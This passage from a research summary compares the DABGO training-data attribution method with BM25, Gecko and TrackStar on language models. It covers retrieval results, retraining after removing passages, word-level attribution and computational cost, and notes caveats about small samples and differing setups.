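On Wikipedia, moving the model only away from the output gave 59.3 per cent, so the second copy helped. When Berdoz and colleagues used only the highest-ranked passage, BM25 did better than DABGO, probably because that passage often shared many words with the output. They also removed the top passages for four outputs from the book data and retrained from scratch. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the outputs more than removing those of BM25, Gecko or TrackStar, but four outputs are a small sample.

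TrackStar's result here is very different from the one Chang and colleagues reported, where TrackStar had more influence than BM25. Berdoz and colleagues left out its correction for directions shared by the prompts, used far smaller models, and explained whole generated passages instead of short factual answers. They also counted changes in either direction. Any of these differences could matter, so the comparison doesn't show that DABGO would win on a large model.

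DABGO can also show which words in a training passage were most affected. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome, the largest changes were in the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", which appeared in both texts. Berdoz and colleagues haven't tested whether such words caused the output.

The main obstacle to using DABGO is computation, because each new output requires two forward passes over the whole training set. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight and token, and training takes about six. For the eight-billion-weight model that Chang and colleagues trained for two epochs on C4, explaining one output would take about a third as much computation as training the model. TrackStar computes the training gradients once and reuses them for any number of prompts, so DABGO is more practical for a small training set and a few outputs.
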